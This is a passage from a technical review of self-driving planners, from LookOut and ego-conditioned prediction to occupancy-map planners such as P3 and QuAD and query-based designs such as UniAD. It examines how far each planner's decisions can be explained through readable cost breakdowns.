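If waiting costs 80, the planner waits in all three cases. If it had instead charged 100 once for a blocked gap, whether by one car or two, the expected cost of going would have been 100, 75 and 50, and it would have waited only in the first case. A sum of correct marginals is never lower than the chance that something is in the way, but it can be higher, which makes the car more cautious than it needs to be.

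The breakdown of costs by object is also misleading. In the first case, removing either car's cost leaves 50, so each car appears to have stopped the ego vehicle on its own. But if exactly one car always enters the gap, removing the first car from the road might well mean that the second is certain to enter, and the gap would be just as blocked as before. The marginal probabilities cannot show this because they don't describe how the two cars' behavior is related.

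A better joint prediction would not change any of these sums, because the expected value of a sum depends only on the marginals. For the joint distribution to affect the plan, the cost must be something other than a plain sum over objects. It could charge for a blocked gap only once, as above, or the planner could be allowed to respond differently to each future.

### A single first move with several plans behind it

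In *LookOut*, Cui, Casas and colleagues (2021) took the second option. They criticized planners that sample each road user's future independently, because these planners consider combinations that cannot happen, such as both directions of traffic moving at once at a four-way stop. They also objected that such planners commit to one long trajectory, even though a car follows only the start of its plan before replanning with new sensor data.

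LookOut detects vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists and predicts 15 futures of the whole scene, each with one trajectory for every road user. A network decodes all the trajectories in a future together, so that they are consistent with each other. Another network assigns each future a probability.

With only fifteen futures, random sampling would waste many of them on differences that don't affect the ego vehicle, such as whether a car two streets away turns left. Cui and colleagues therefore trained the network that selects the futures with a reward for pairs of futures that would lead the ego vehicle to drive differently. They kept the decoder fixed during this stage because training could otherwise have increased the reward by making the decoder place other vehicles directly in front of the ego vehicle.

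The planner then looks for an action a for the next second, with a continuation b of four more seconds for each future Yₖ:

a* = arg min [ maxₖ c(a, Yₖ) + Σₖ p(Yₖ) · min_b c(b, Yₖ) ]

The first part takes the action's highest cost across all the predicted futures, however unlikely, so the car doesn't accept a risk in the next second just because it is improbable. The second part takes the lowest cost of continuing in each future and adds these costs up, weighted by each future's probability. The continuation can differ between futures, but the first second has to be the same for all of them. In each planning step, LookOut compares about 240 first actions, with about 260 continuations for each.

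In another invented example, an oncoming car either waits (probability 0.8) or turns across the ego vehicle's path (0.2).

| First second | Cost of first second | Continuation if the car waits | Continuation if it turns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 0 | 0 | 40 (emergency braking) | 8 |
| Ease off | 2 | 1 | 10 (gentle braking) | 4.8 |
| Brake | 12 | 3 | 0 | 14.4 |

The planner eases off. If it had to fix all five seconds in advance and could only keep its speed, at a cost of 0.2 × 100 = 20, or brake to a stop, at a cost of 15, it would brake. Without the future in which the car turns, keeping speed would have the lowest cost, at 0 against 3 for easing off, so the choice to ease off depends on that future. A display could show that future with the planner's contingency plan for it.

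An explanation based on joint prediction points to a possible future for the whole scene rather than to a single object. If five road users behave differently in that future, someone still has to work out which of them affected the car's action. But the explanation can capture interactions that separate costs for each object cannot, such as the car slowing down because the van might pull out while the cyclist was passing it.

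LookOut's explanation also comes closer to being complete. Its cost c is a weighted sum of hand-designed terms for collisions, following distance, lanes, speed limits, red lights, comfort and progress, with no learned term that reads the scene features. Other road users can affect the choice of plan only through their detections and predicted trajectories. The step from the predicted futures to the plan can therefore be inspected, but why the network assigned a high probability to a particular future remains unexplained, because that depends on learned features. The drawback is that if the detector misses a pedestrian, no term in the cost function accounts for her, whereas DSDNet's learned term might still have made the car brake, though without an explanation.

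Cui and colleagues tested LookOut in closed-loop simulations of about 18 seconds each, which they recreated from real recordings and chose for their difficulty. The simulator generated LiDAR data, and other road users began to react to the ego vehicle once it departed from the human driver's actions. For comparison, they paired several forecasting models with LookOut's contingency planner and, separately, with PLT, an earlier planner that picks one trajectory for all futures.

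| Forecasts | Planner | Simulations with a collision (%) | Average progress (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LookOut (joint, selected for diversity) | Contingency | 7.93 | 62.65 |
| LookOut | Single trajectory | 12.80 | 55.87 |
| ILVM (joint, random samples) | Contingency | 9.15 | 64.90 |
| ILVM | Single trajectory | 10.98 | 60.80 |
| CVAE (each road user separately) | Contingency | 9.76 | 61.51 |
| CVAE | Single trajectory | 8.54 | 55.93 |

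LookOut had the fewest collisions, and it drove 790 metres per collision, compared with 655 for the best rival that used the single-trajectory planner. Every collision rate the paper reports for these simulations is a multiple of 1/164, which suggests that there were 164 simulated scenarios. If so, LookOut collided in 13 of them, only one fewer than the runner-up, whose forecasts treated each road user separately.

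The choice of planner made a bigger difference. With the same LookOut forecasts, a contingency planner, which plans for each future separately, had about 13 collisions instead of 21, and the car also travelled farther. It is less clear how much of this improvement depends on forecasting road users jointly. With CVAE, which forecasts each road user separately, the contingency planner gave slightly worse results, which fits the idea that it needs futures in which road users' movements are consistent with each other. But three other models that forecast each road user separately had fewer collisions with the contingency planner than without it.

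### "It will yield if I go"

DSDNet and LookOut are both limited by finishing their predictions before they compare plans, so the predictions are the same for every candidate plan. LookOut's contingency plans let the ego vehicle react to other drivers, but its 15 predicted futures do not change with the plan the ego vehicle chooses.

In dense traffic, drivers rarely leave a gap unprompted, but most will make room once a car starts to merge. Suppose the car alongside slows down in 20% of cases overall, but in 90% of cases if the ego vehicle begins to merge, and that merging when it does not slow has a cost of 100. A planner that uses the overall figure assigns merging an expected cost of 0.8 × 100 = 80, while one that uses the conditional figure assigns it 10. If waiting has a cost of 25, the first planner waits, then repeats the same calculation a second later and waits again. Roboticists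 call the extreme version of this the frozen-robot problem. *INTERACT* (Distelzweig, Look and colleagues, 2026) points out that more accurate forecasts cannot solve it, because the forecast is still not linked to the plan.

In DSDNet's notation, the planner uses p(sᵢ | X) where it needs p(sᵢ | τ, X), the probability of a road user's trajectory given the ego vehicle's own. Estimating the latter is usually called ego-conditioned prediction. *PRECOG* (2019) introduced an early version, a forecasting model in which setting the ego vehicle's goal changes the forecasts for other road users.

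In *Deep Structured Reactive Planning*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to a design much like DSDNet, which they describe as unable to plan reactively. They put the ego vehicle into the energy function as one more road user. For each candidate τ, the planner holds the ego vehicle's trajectory fixed, reruns message passing to update the other road users' probabilities, and uses these to compute the collision cost. It also adds the other drivers' own trajectory costs, so a plan scores worse if it works only by forcing someone else into an awkward manoeuvre.

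In closed-loop simulations of merges and turns, this planner completed 70% of manoeuvres in CARLA, compared with 46% for a version whose predictions ignored the ego vehicle's plan. In the Simba simulator, the figures were 82% and 70%. The two versions had the same collision rate in each simulator, 5.0% in CARLA and 3.5% in Simba. Since they also share the same energy function, the comparison indicates that conditioning predictions on the plan produced the gain.

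Ego-conditioned predictions are also harder to check than ordinary forecasts, which turn out right or wrong within seconds. The model makes one forecast for each candidate plan, and only the forecast for the chosen plan can be compared with what happens. If the car waited because it predicted that a van would not yield, nobody will find out whether the van would have yielded. The low cost of a merge likewise depends on the assumption that another driver will yield, and a display that shows only the van's predicted path leaves that assumption out.

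The training data raises a related difficulty, because each recording contains just one ego trajectory. *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (2022) shows an encounter in which the model sensibly predicts that the other vehicle will go first if the ego vehicle plans to stop and yield if it plans to go. In a different scene, the predicted vehicles failed to react to some candidate plans and drove into the ego vehicle, which the paper attributes to candidates that differ from anything in the training data. A model can also overestimate how much other vehicles react. Human drivers often go because they have already seen the other car slow down, but a model may learn from such recordings that going causes others to yield.

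### Newer ways to let plans and forecasts affect each other

Running a large prediction network once for every candidate is slow. *Huang, Karkus and colleagues (2023), in *DTPP*,* found a cheaper way.

Their network encodes the scene once, takes a whole tree of possible ego trajectories as a single query, and predicts a response to every branch in one pass. A planning step took 98 milliseconds, compared with 599 for a version that encoded the scene again for each plan. The survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) describes the underlying approach, sampling ego trajectories and predicting everyone else's motion for each, as probably the more common one.

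DTPP builds its tree in two stages. It samples up to 30 trajectories for the first three seconds, predicts how other road users would respond to each, and keeps the five with the lowest cost. It then extends each of these to eight seconds in six ways. A mask in the network makes the prediction for each moment depend only on what the ego vehicle has done by then, so other drivers can't respond to a turn before it happens.

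DTPP scored 0.898 out of 1 with reactive traffic on 200 closed-loop scenarios from nuPlan, a benchmark that the self-driving company Motional built from recorded driving.

The same planner with unconditioned predictions scored 0.841, even though those predictions were slightly more accurate (an error of 0.66 metres after three seconds, against 0.69). The accuracy figure covers only the branch the planner selected, but choosing a good branch depends on predicting how the branches differ.

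DTPP's costs are harder to itemize by object than DSDNet's. One term is a readable collision cost that rises as the ego vehicle gets closer to each predicted road user. DTPP also uses five learned interaction features. To compute them, the network turns each road user's relative position, heading and speed into 256 numbers and keeps only the largest value of each number across all road users, so the result is not a sum with one entry per object. The readable term mattered less than the learned features in Huang and colleagues' ablations of DTPP, where removing the collision cost lowered the score to 0.865 and removing the learned features lowered it to 0.797.

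Huang, Liu and Lv (2023), in *GameFormer*, object that conditioning on the ego plan is still one-way, with the ego vehicle leading and everyone else following. Their alternative draws on level-k game theory, a model of how people reason about each other. At level 0, the network predicts the future of each road user, including the ego vehicle, without considering what the others will do. At each higher level, it predicts each road user's future again as a response to the others' futures from the level below. In open-loop tests on interactive scenes from the Waymo dataset, the share of plans that collided fell from 3.8% at level 0 to 2.0% at level 4, then rose slightly with further levels.

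A person can inspect the trajectories at each level and see, for example, the ego vehicle's plan change from going to waiting once the model accounts for an oncoming car. But GameFormer's basic plan is the most likely ego trajectory that the network outputs at the last level, so it has no costs to break down. The network also produces a single joint prediction for all agents. Distelzweig and colleagues criticize such joint methods for assuming that all vehicles pursue a common objective, and reserve the term "bidirectional" for planners that compare what would happen under alternative plans.

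More recent papers differ in how they condition the forecast on the plan. *Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving* (2025) uses a learned model of driver behaviour to simulate the surrounding traffic step by step around the ego vehicle's planned path, so the other vehicles also react to each other. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026) makes the whole predicted distribution depend on the trajectory that the planner is adjusting, so the expected cost reflects how uncertain the other drivers' behaviour is under each plan.

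Distelzweig and colleagues built the INTERACT planner on the assumption that drivers respond to a car's apparent intention and hardly at all to its exact path. The planner therefore needs only five representative trajectories, which might include merging early, merging late and staying in lane. A separate prediction network forecasts how other drivers would react to each one. The planner then adjusts each trajectory using its forecast, and penalizes changes so large that the forecast would no longer apply.

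In tests of INTERACT on a set of difficult nuPlan scenarios, replacing the conditioned forecasts with unconditioned ones raised the score by only 0.14 points out of 100. On 30 lane-change scenarios from the interPlan benchmark, the same replacement lowered the score by 4.36 points, mostly because the car made less progress. Thirty scenarios are not many, but one would expect this pattern if the ego vehicle's influence on others matters in merges and seldom elsewhere.

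It also helps explain why simple planners have been hard to beat. In the same paper's comparison on a standard set of 1,118 nuPlan scenarios, GameFormer scored 79.8 and DTPP 66.1, while a rule-based planner that assumes everyone else will hold their current speed scored 92.1. On the interPlan lane changes, the order partly reversed, with DTPP scoring 67.9 and the rule-based planner 61.6.

With conditioned forecasts, a planner may adjust its trajectory to exploit reactions that the network predicted for a different plan. This happened when Distelzweig and colleagues removed the penalty for straying. The planner made more progress, but its time-to-collision score fell by more than six points on both sets of scenarios. The adjusted trajectories would have looked safe on a display because the predicted cars moved out of the way.

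## Occupancy maps in place of objects

DSDNet and LookOut start from a list of detected objects, so a pedestrian missing from the list gets no forecast and adds no collision cost. Sadat and colleagues designed their planner, P3, to work without a list. Its network predicts occupancy, and the planner raises the cost of any trajectory through places likely to be occupied.

### What a detection threshold removes

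Engineers can lower a detector's confidence threshold to miss fewer cyclists, but the car will then brake more often for cyclists who aren't there.

A confidence threshold either keeps a detection or discards it, wherever the threshold is set. A planner could instead weight the collision penalty by the probability itself. If the penalty were 100 and a half-hidden cyclist had a confidence of 0.4, the planner would add 40 to the cost of a path that would hit the cyclist, which might well be enough to slow the car down.

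Biswas and colleagues regard the need to choose which detections to keep as the hardest flaw of object-based systems to repair. Researchers have reduced other losses of information by training several stages together, but a list of objects still requires that choice. Designers could keep every box and weight it by its confidence. However, the many low-confidence boxes overlap, so the planner would count the same cyclist several times unless software first identified the duplicates. According to Sadat and colleagues, companies instead add a second, separately trained system to catch what perception misses, and when the two systems disagree, it is hard to know which to trust.

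Occupancy maps avoid the problem only if no later step applies a threshold. *Rethinking Learned Occupancy in Autonomous Active Mapping with Observation-Gated Filtering* (2026) studies a robot that maps unfamiliar spaces. Its software marks each point as occupied or free, using a cut-off of 0.5, before the planner receives the map. A point with a 0.4 probability of being occupied is therefore treated as free, just as a detector discards an object that scores below its threshold. *FloCOS* (2026), a forecasting method for driving, turns its predictions into regions that the ego vehicle's trajectory must stay out of. The planner treats everywhere else as free of other vehicles, so if a region is too small, the ego vehicle may plan to drive where another car is about to be.

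### P3's map of the next five seconds

P3 takes in ten LiDAR sweeps and a high-definition map, as the 2019 planner did, plus the car's intended route. For each of 11 moments, from the present to five seconds ahead, it predicts occupancy on a grid of about 70,000 cells, each 40 centimetres wide. The designers rejected 80-centimetre cells because a narrow gap beside a parked car could look closed at that resolution.

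The network makes separate predictions for vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. For vehicles, each cell has several possible states, whose probabilities add up to 1:

- free
- occupied by an oncoming vehicle
- occupied by a vehicle on a conflicting path, such as one crossing the junction
- occupied by a vehicle on the ego vehicle's own route
- occupied by a stationary vehicle, such as a parked car
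- occupied by some other vehicle, such as one in a turning lane that the ego vehicle won't use
- occupied by a vehicle completely hidden from the sensors

These categories depend on the route, so a car that is oncoming for one route may be irrelevant for another. Sadat and colleagues separated the categories so that the planner could learn a different cost for each. A parked car, for example, is unlikely to move and needs less clearance than one speeding towards a junction. They gave hidden pedestrians and cyclists their own category, but did not divide pedestrians and cyclists by where they are or how they move, because they wanted the car to be careful around them in every case. Two classes can occupy the same cell, as when someone is getting out of a car.

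The network builds the forecast in half-second steps. For each class it first gives every cell a score for each state at the present moment, then repeatedly adds a correction:

lₜ = lₜ₋₁ + U(F, l₀, …, lₜ₋₁)

Here lₜ stands for the scores at step t, F for the features computed from the sensors and map, and U for a small network. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose a cell has a score of 2 for "free" and 0 for "oncoming", and the other states have negligible probability. The probability of an oncoming vehicle is e⁰/(e² + e⁰), or about 12%. If the next correction is −1 for "free" and +2 for "oncoming", the scores become 1 and 2, and the probability rises to 73%.

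Basing each occupancy prediction on earlier ones helps because in five seconds, a car travelling at 15 metres per second moves 75 metres from the laser points that revealed it. Sadat and colleagues also found that this method made predicted occupancy change more smoothly over time, which improved safety.

The probabilities are marginal, meaning that each one describes a single cell without regard to the others. A car that might turn or go straight appears as two patches, each perhaps at 0.5, and the map doesn't show that both patches are the same car or that it can't be in both places.

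### How a cost breakdown reads

P3 samples trajectories that follow the lanes, with variations such as moving over slightly to pass an obstacle. The safety part of the cost for a trajectory τ is:

f_o(τ) = Σₜ Σ_c [ w_c · o_c(τ, t, 0) + w_cv · o_c(τ, t, λ) · v(τ, t) ]

The sums run over time steps t and occupancy categories c. To find o_c(τ, t, 0), the planner places the outline of the ego vehicle where it would be at time t and takes the highest probability of category c in any cell the outline touches. For o_c(τ, t, λ), it first widens the outline by a safety margin λ. The ego vehicle's speed is v, and w_c and w_cv are learned weights. The first term penalizes driving into occupied space, and the second penalizes driving fast near it.

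Suppose the ego vehicle wants to turn left across oncoming traffic. Two seconds into the turn it would be moving at 6 metres per second, with a highest probability of an oncoming vehicle of 0.3 under its outline and 0.5 within the margin. With weights of 40 and 2, that moment adds 40 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.5 × 6 = 18. Adding up all the moments might give this invented breakdown:

| Source of cost | Turn now | Wait |
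|---|---|---|
| Oncoming vehicles | 31 | 2 |
| Parked vehicles | 4 | 1 |
| Pedestrians | 3 | 1 |
| Hidden vehicles | 5 | 1 |
| Traffic rules and lanes | 0 | 0 |
| Discomfort | 4 | 6 |
| Progress (a reward) | −15 | −3 |
| Total | 32 | 8 |

The car waits. Without the costs for oncoming vehicles, the totals would be 1 and 6 and the car would turn, so a person can see that it waits because of oncoming traffic. An engineer can also find the cells that produced the 31 and check whether a vehicle arrived there.

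The costs in the rows below the safety costs depend on the map, the route, the traffic lights and the trajectory itself. P3 has no counterpart to DSDNet's learned cost, which could raise a trajectory's total for any reason in the sensor data. P3 uses its occupancy maps to choose between candidate trajectories, and other road users can affect that choice only through those maps. However, as with LookOut's predicted futures, it remains unexplained why the network predicted a particular value, such as 0.3 for a cell.

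Sadat and colleagues call it conservative to use the highest cell probability. This is more conservative than using the average, but it can still understate the risk. If another vehicle is certain to hit the ego vehicle and equally likely to strike the front or the rear, the cells at each end may have an occupancy probability of 0.5, and the planner then uses a collision probability of 0.5 instead of 1.

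### Choosing the trajectories before predicting occupancy

In *MP3* (2021), Casas, Sadat and Urtasun removed the high-definition map. Such maps are expensive, and a car must know its position to within centimetres to use one. MP3's network instead predicts the road layout from sensor data, so a person can check the predicted layout against the street too.

MP3 also predicts a motion field, which gives each cell a few possible movements and a probability for each. It then calculates future occupancy by moving the present occupancy accordingly. The field supplies speeds, which P3's maps lack, so MP3 can penalize following another vehicle too closely. P3 includes this penalty only in versions that detect boxes. Mahjourian, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested the motion-field approach in *Occupancy Flow Fields for Motion Forecasting in Autonomous Driving*. They found that with three movements per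 cell, occupancy can spread to only a few places at each step, and a predicted vehicle can break up into scattered pixels where motion is uncertain.

An ego vehicle can reach only a small part of the grid within five seconds, so most of a full occupancy map covers places where no candidate trajectory goes. Biswas and colleagues therefore changed the order of the steps in their planner, QuAD, which first generates the candidates and then predicts occupancy only at the points they would touch or pass close to.

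One network turns five LiDAR sweeps and the lane map into a feature grid Z. A second network, ψ, takes a position and time q = (x, y, t) and returns the probability that a road user will be there at that time. It reads the features at that position and at other positions it selects. These other positions matter on a highway, where the car that will occupy a spot in five seconds may now be 150 to 200 metres away.

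For each half-second of each candidate trajectory, software covers the ego vehicle's box with a grid of points and adds copies in front, behind and on both sides. Many candidates overlap, especially near the start, so rounding the points to the nearest half-metre and querying each one once cuts the number of queries from millions to tens of thousands, and the running time from about 700 to 250 milliseconds.

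The collision cost is:

w_col Σₜ (T − t) · max ψ(q, Z), over all points q in the ego vehicle's box at time t

The factor T − t makes early collisions count more. With ten steps, numbered 0 to 9, a probability of 0.3 contributes 3 at the first step and 0.3 at the last, before weighting by w_col. The planner also stretches the box to cover the distance driven before the next step, since a car at 30 metres per second moves 15 metres in half a second and could otherwise pass through an obstacle undetected between two checks. Similar costs cover the space ahead, behind and to the sides. Biswas and colleagues say these costs decrease with distance, but the formula in their appendix increases with distance, probably by mistake.

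QuAD's pictures show occupancy across the whole road, but Biswas and colleagues made them only for illustration, by querying a regular grid, and the planner never computes them. The pictures are still tied much more closely to the planner than the 2019 planner's boxes are to its costs, because both the pictures and the planner get their occupancy values from the same function ψ. Apart from the rounding of the query points, those values can't differ for the same place.

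Some recent occupancy models connect the map to the planned trajectory less directly. *GEM* (2026) predicts future occupancy and the ego vehicle's trajectory together from camera images, and the paper argues that this "encourages consistency" between them. Encouraging consistency during training is a weaker link than computing a cost from the map, because two outputs predicted together can still diverge. Mei, Yang and colleagues (2025) share QuAD's concern about wasted effort. In *Vision-Centric 4D Occupancy Forecasting and Planning via Implicit Residual World Models*, they object that reconstructing whole future scenes uses much of a network's capacity on backgrounds that don't move.

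### Something oncoming, but which car?

Suppose a car and a van are both approaching as the ego vehicle waits to turn left. P3's breakdown gives a total cost of 31 for oncoming vehicles, but doesn't show how much of it comes from the van. DSDNet could assign a separate cost to each vehicle it had detected. P3 can assign a cost for a vehicle that no detector would have reported, but it can't identify which vehicle the cost came from.

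Its categories don't always correspond to separate vehicles either. In one of Sadat and colleagues' examples, a single car's possible futures are split between the oncoming and conflicting categories, so its costs would be spread over two rows of the table. In another, the patch for a garbage truck also covers a person beside the truck. QuAD's occupancy has no categories, so its breakdown can show a high collision cost but not whether the network predicts a car or a lorry.

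One remedy is to run a detector and tracker as well and match the occupancy to their boxes. This is easy for the present moment, when a patch and a box either overlap or don't. Matching a patch two seconds ahead also requires a forecast for each tracked vehicle, and the match is reliable only if these forecasts agree with the occupancy network. Objects below the detector's threshold still have no label, so the car could brake for the half-hidden cyclist without the display being able to identify her.

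Mahjourian and colleagues, most of them at Waymo, recover object identities by tracing motion backwards. Their network gives every cell in a future map a flow vector pointing to where its contents were one step earlier. If the vector points three cells to the left, the software moves to that cell in the previous step's map, reads the vector there and repeats the process until it reaches the present. If it ends up inside the box of tracked vehicle 7, it labels the original future cell 7.

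The method works well for the near future and less well further ahead. On a public dataset of vehicles in interactive traffic, it correctly labelled 95% of the cells that vehicles actually occupied after 0.3 seconds, 83% after 1.5 seconds and 75% after three. Without an extra training loss that made the flow and the occupancy agree, the three-second figure was 64%.

Each cell has only one flow vector for vehicles, so if its occupancy comes partly from the silver car and partly from the van, the trace leads to just one of them. Mahjourian and colleagues describe the resulting label as the vehicle that *could* be there. Their network also takes tracked boxes as input, so the method needs a detector. The network has a separate output for road users who are currently hidden, and these have no present box to trace back to.

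*DIO* (Diehl, Sykora and colleagues, 2025) predicts the occupancy of the whole scene. When another system, such as a 3D detector, points to an object, *DIO* also predicts that object's share of the occupancy. It can do this only for objects the other system picks out, so the detection threshold again limits which objects can have their own map. If a planner used the whole-scene map to score trajectories, the single-object maps would be a faithful breakdown only if they added up to the whole-scene map.

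Even if the trace leads to the correct vehicle, it may be misleading about why the ego vehicle waited. P3 penalizes only the highest probability under the outline, so at any moment one vehicle can hide another's effect. Suppose the silver car has a 0.50 probability of crossing the front of the outline and the van has a 0.45 probability of crossing the rear. The trace would lead to the silver car, but removing that car would lower the penalized probability only to 0.45, and the ego vehicle would probably still wait.

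### When a probability turns into a cost

A person can read an occupancy map correctly only if its probabilities are calibrated. If the network assigns a 30% probability to many cells, about 30% of them should turn out to be occupied. Whether this holds depends on the network's training, which differs between P3 and QuAD.

P3 trains everything together, with the combined loss:

L = λ_S L_S + λ_M L_M

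L_S compares the predicted occupancy with where road users were. L_M is a max-margin planning loss like the one in the 2019 planner, which trains the planner to assign a lower cost to the human driver's trajectory than to the alternatives. Because the planner computes its safety costs from the predicted occupancy, training can reduce L_M by adjusting either the weights in the cost formula or the occupancy itself.

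If the human drivers in the recordings always slow down outside a certain kind of school, even when the pavement is empty, the planner needs a higher cost for driving fast there. Its other costs may be unable to express this, in which case training could raise the predicted probability of pedestrians outside such schools. The car would slow down as the humans did, and the display would show probable pedestrians on an empty pavement. The map would still be complete in the formal sense, since the caution reaches the plan through it, but its pedestrian probabilities would partly represent a cost.

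L_S counters this drift by penalizing predicted occupancy where there was none. Sadat and colleagues weight L_S by λ_S = 1 and the planning loss L_M by λ_M = 0.001. They also scale the training signal that passes from the planner to the predictor, because training was otherwise unstable. The 1,000-to-1 ratio doesn't show how strongly the planning loss still affects the predictions, because the two losses measure different things. Comparing the predicted probabilities with how often cells were occupied would measure this effect, but Sadat and colleagues report driving results, not this comparison.

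P3's probabilities would probably be distorted even without the planning loss. Nearly all cells are free, so Sadat and colleagues balance the training data by drawing a random tenth of the free cells and keeping only those the network gets most wrong, up to ten for each occupied cell. If 10 of 100 similar cells are occupied, training uses all 10 but on average at most 9 of the 90 free ones, so a network that fits this data well would predict an occupancy probability of at least 53% instead of 10%. The learned weights can compensate for this inflation, so the car may still drive well, but a passenger who sees 53% on a screen would think the cell is much more likely to be occupied than it is.

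QuAD first trains its occupancy network on points spread evenly over space and time, which avoids P3's sampling distortion. It then freezes the network and trains only the weights that combine the costs. Freezing is meant to preserve the meaning of the occupancy and let the weights adapt to stable predictions. MP3 had frozen its predictor three years earlier because this made training more stable.

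When the predictor is frozen, the planning loss can no longer train it to avoid the errors that matter for driving, which is the same weakness that separately trained stages had. In Sadat and colleagues' tests, joint training reduced collisions slightly. The comparison between QuAD and P3 doesn't show whether joint training or freezing is better, because Biswas and colleagues also trained their version of P3 in two stages.

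A frozen predictor can also be wrong in unfamiliar traffic. QuAD's predictor learned occupancy from ordinary simulated highway driving, whereas the planner's weights came from dangerous situations such as sudden cut-ins. A predicted occupancy probability of 10% that was right on average in ordinary traffic may be too low just before a cut-in. Even from an accurate map, a reader can infer little about what the planner will do, because its actions also depend heavily on the weights. With the same frozen predictor, QuAD collided in 36.3% of difficult scenarios when its weights came from ordinary driving and in 1.6% when they came from difficult driving.

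Training signals other than the planning loss can also change what an occupancy value means. In *A Physics-informed End-to-End Occupancy Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2025) guide the training of their occupancy maps with artificial potential fields, a robotics technique that treats obstacles as if they repelled the vehicle. Their aim is to make the maps physically plausible and to need less data. But a repulsive field extends beyond the obstacle. If the guidance raises the values around a parked car as well as on it, the map shows where the ego vehicle should not go rather than where the parked car is.

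## Planners that pass learned vectors between detection, prediction and planning

DSDNet, LookOut and P3 compute costs from quantities that a person can read, such as the probability that a car will be in a certain place two seconds from now. After 2022, many researchers switched to a different design. Their networks store information about each road user in a query, a learned vector whose numbers have no assigned meanings. One part of the network can turn a cyclist's query into a box and another can turn it into a predicted path, but the planner uses the query itself or something computed from it. The display may then show a correct box around the cyclist while the planner responds to something about her that the box leaves out.

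### How a query gathers information

A query starts as a list of numbers fixed by training and gathers information about the current scene through attention. Each item that it can draw on, such as a cell of the BEV grid or another road user, has a key k, which the network compares with the query q, and a value v, which holds the information on offer:

new information = Σᵢ wᵢ vᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(q · kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q · kⱼ)

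The product q · kᵢ is a score for how well the query and the key match, and the attention weights wᵢ add up to 1. If the ego vehicle's query scores 2 against a van and 0 against a parked car, the weights are about 88% and 12%, so most of the new information comes from the van. The network adds this information to the query and usually repeats the process several times.

A slight change in a key changes the weights slightly, so training can use an error in the plan to correct the parts of the network that found the van. Boxes are harder to train through because detectors usually delete duplicates, and training has no gradual change to work with when a rule either keeps or deletes a box. According to *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023), queries also soften the effect of detection errors on later stages, because a query draws on a wider area than a box covers.

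### UniAD, from the cameras to the plan

Hu and colleagues' planner, UniAD (Unified Autonomous Driving), became the model for a lot of later work. Guan and colleagues call it a conceptual turning point because it organized detection, tracking, mapping, prediction and occupancy around the final plan. UniAD uses cameras around the car, without LiDAR or a high-definition map. A network turns the camera images into a BEV grid of 200 by 200 cells, each about half a metre wide and holding 256 numbers. Five modules then work from this grid.

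The tracking module starts with 900 object queries that search the grid for road users. Once a query has found one, it follows that road user from frame to frame. UniAD accepts a new object only if its confidence score reaches 0.4, and drops a tracked one after its score has stayed below 0.35 for two seconds, according to Hu and colleagues' appendix. The module also has one query for the ego vehicle.

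The mapping module uses 300 queries to find lanes, dividers and pedestrian crossings, and one more for the drivable area. A person can compare the resulting map with the street.

In the motion module, each road user's query draws on the other road users' queries, the map queries, and the BEV features around that road user's currently predicted endpoint. The module outputs six possible trajectories for each road user over the next six seconds, with a score for each trajectory. These predictions are marginal, because each road user has its own scores and the output doesn't link a particular trajectory of the cyclist to a particular trajectory of the oncoming car. Hu and colleagues call them joint because the queries interact and the network forecasts everyone in one pass. The ego query passes through the same module and yields a rough forecast of the ego vehicle's path.

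UniAD's occupancy module predicts where each tracked road user is now and will be over the next two seconds. It multiplies a vector for the road user with a vector for each cell, which gives every road user a separate occupancy map. Unlike P3's maps, these show which car a patch belongs to. But UniAD loses P3's main advantage, because a half-hidden cyclist whose score is too low for the tracker has no query and therefore no occupancy map.

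The planning module in Hu and colleagues' system directly receives two versions of the ego query (one from the tracking module and one from the motion module), a navigation command ("turn left", "turn right" or "keep forward") and the BEV features. It doesn't receive the boxes, the predicted paths, the map or the other road users' queries. Hu and colleagues write that the module "takes all upstream results into consideration", but the other road users' queries can affect the plan only through information the ego query absorbed from them earlier.

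The planner combines the two ego queries with the command. The ego query from the motion module covers six possible futures, so the planner keeps the largest value of each vector element across the six. The result then attends to the BEV features in three rounds, and a small network converts it into six positions covering the next three seconds.

After that, a final step moves the trajectory away from predicted occupancy:

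τ* = arg min [ λ_coord ‖τ − τ̂‖ + λ_obs Σₜ D(τₜ, Ôₜ) ], over trajectories τ

Here τ̂ is the network's trajectory, Ôₜ is the predicted occupancy at time t, and τ* is the trajectory the car will follow. The first term penalizes moving away from τ̂. In the second, D adds a penalty for every occupied cell within five metres of the car's position. This penalty shrinks quickly with distance, from 0.242 per cell at one metre to 0.054 at two metres. Hu and colleagues set λ_coord to 1 and λ_obs to 5.

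If ten occupied cells each lie one metre from a planned position, their total penalty is 5 × 10 × 0.242 = 12.1. If moving the position by one metre puts it two metres from every cell, that penalty falls to 2.7, and the move adds a penalty of 1. The total falls from 12.1 to 3.7, so the planner makes the move.

This step is the only place where UniAD's planner uses a displayed output directly. An engineer can compare τ̂ with τ* to see exactly how much the occupancy map changed the plan. If τ* passes a parked van half a metre further out than τ̂ does, the displayed occupancy explains that half-metre, but it can't explain τ̂ itself. If τ̂ already included braking for a cyclist, the final step might change nothing, and the reason for braking would lie in the ego queries and the BEV features.

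UniAD's outputs are readable, but occupancy is the only one that its structure suggests the planner uses. Training also penalizes plans in which the ego vehicle's box, at its actual size or enlarged by up to a metre, overlaps other road users' boxes. Like the 2019 planner's collision penalty, this penalty affects the car after training only through the network's weights.

The outputs don't show everything the planner can use, because it also gets camera information through the BEV features. In an example from Hu and colleagues, the tracker missed two vehicles near a junction. It detected one, which was approaching fast, only in a later frame, and it missed the other, which was standing still, in both frames. The planner's attention was still strong around both vehicles, although this doesn't prove that either one changed the plan. Hu and colleagues present the example as evidence of robustness,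 and a planner that can respond to a car its detector missed is probably safer. But its actions are harder to explain, since a passenger might feel the car slow down while the screen showed an empty road.

### VAD removes the second route

*VAD* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes the road with lines and points instead of grids. It decodes each road user into a box and several possible paths, and the map into lane dividers, road boundaries and pedestrian crossings. The "vectorized" in its full name refers to these lines. Like UniAD, it also keeps a learned query for each object and map line.

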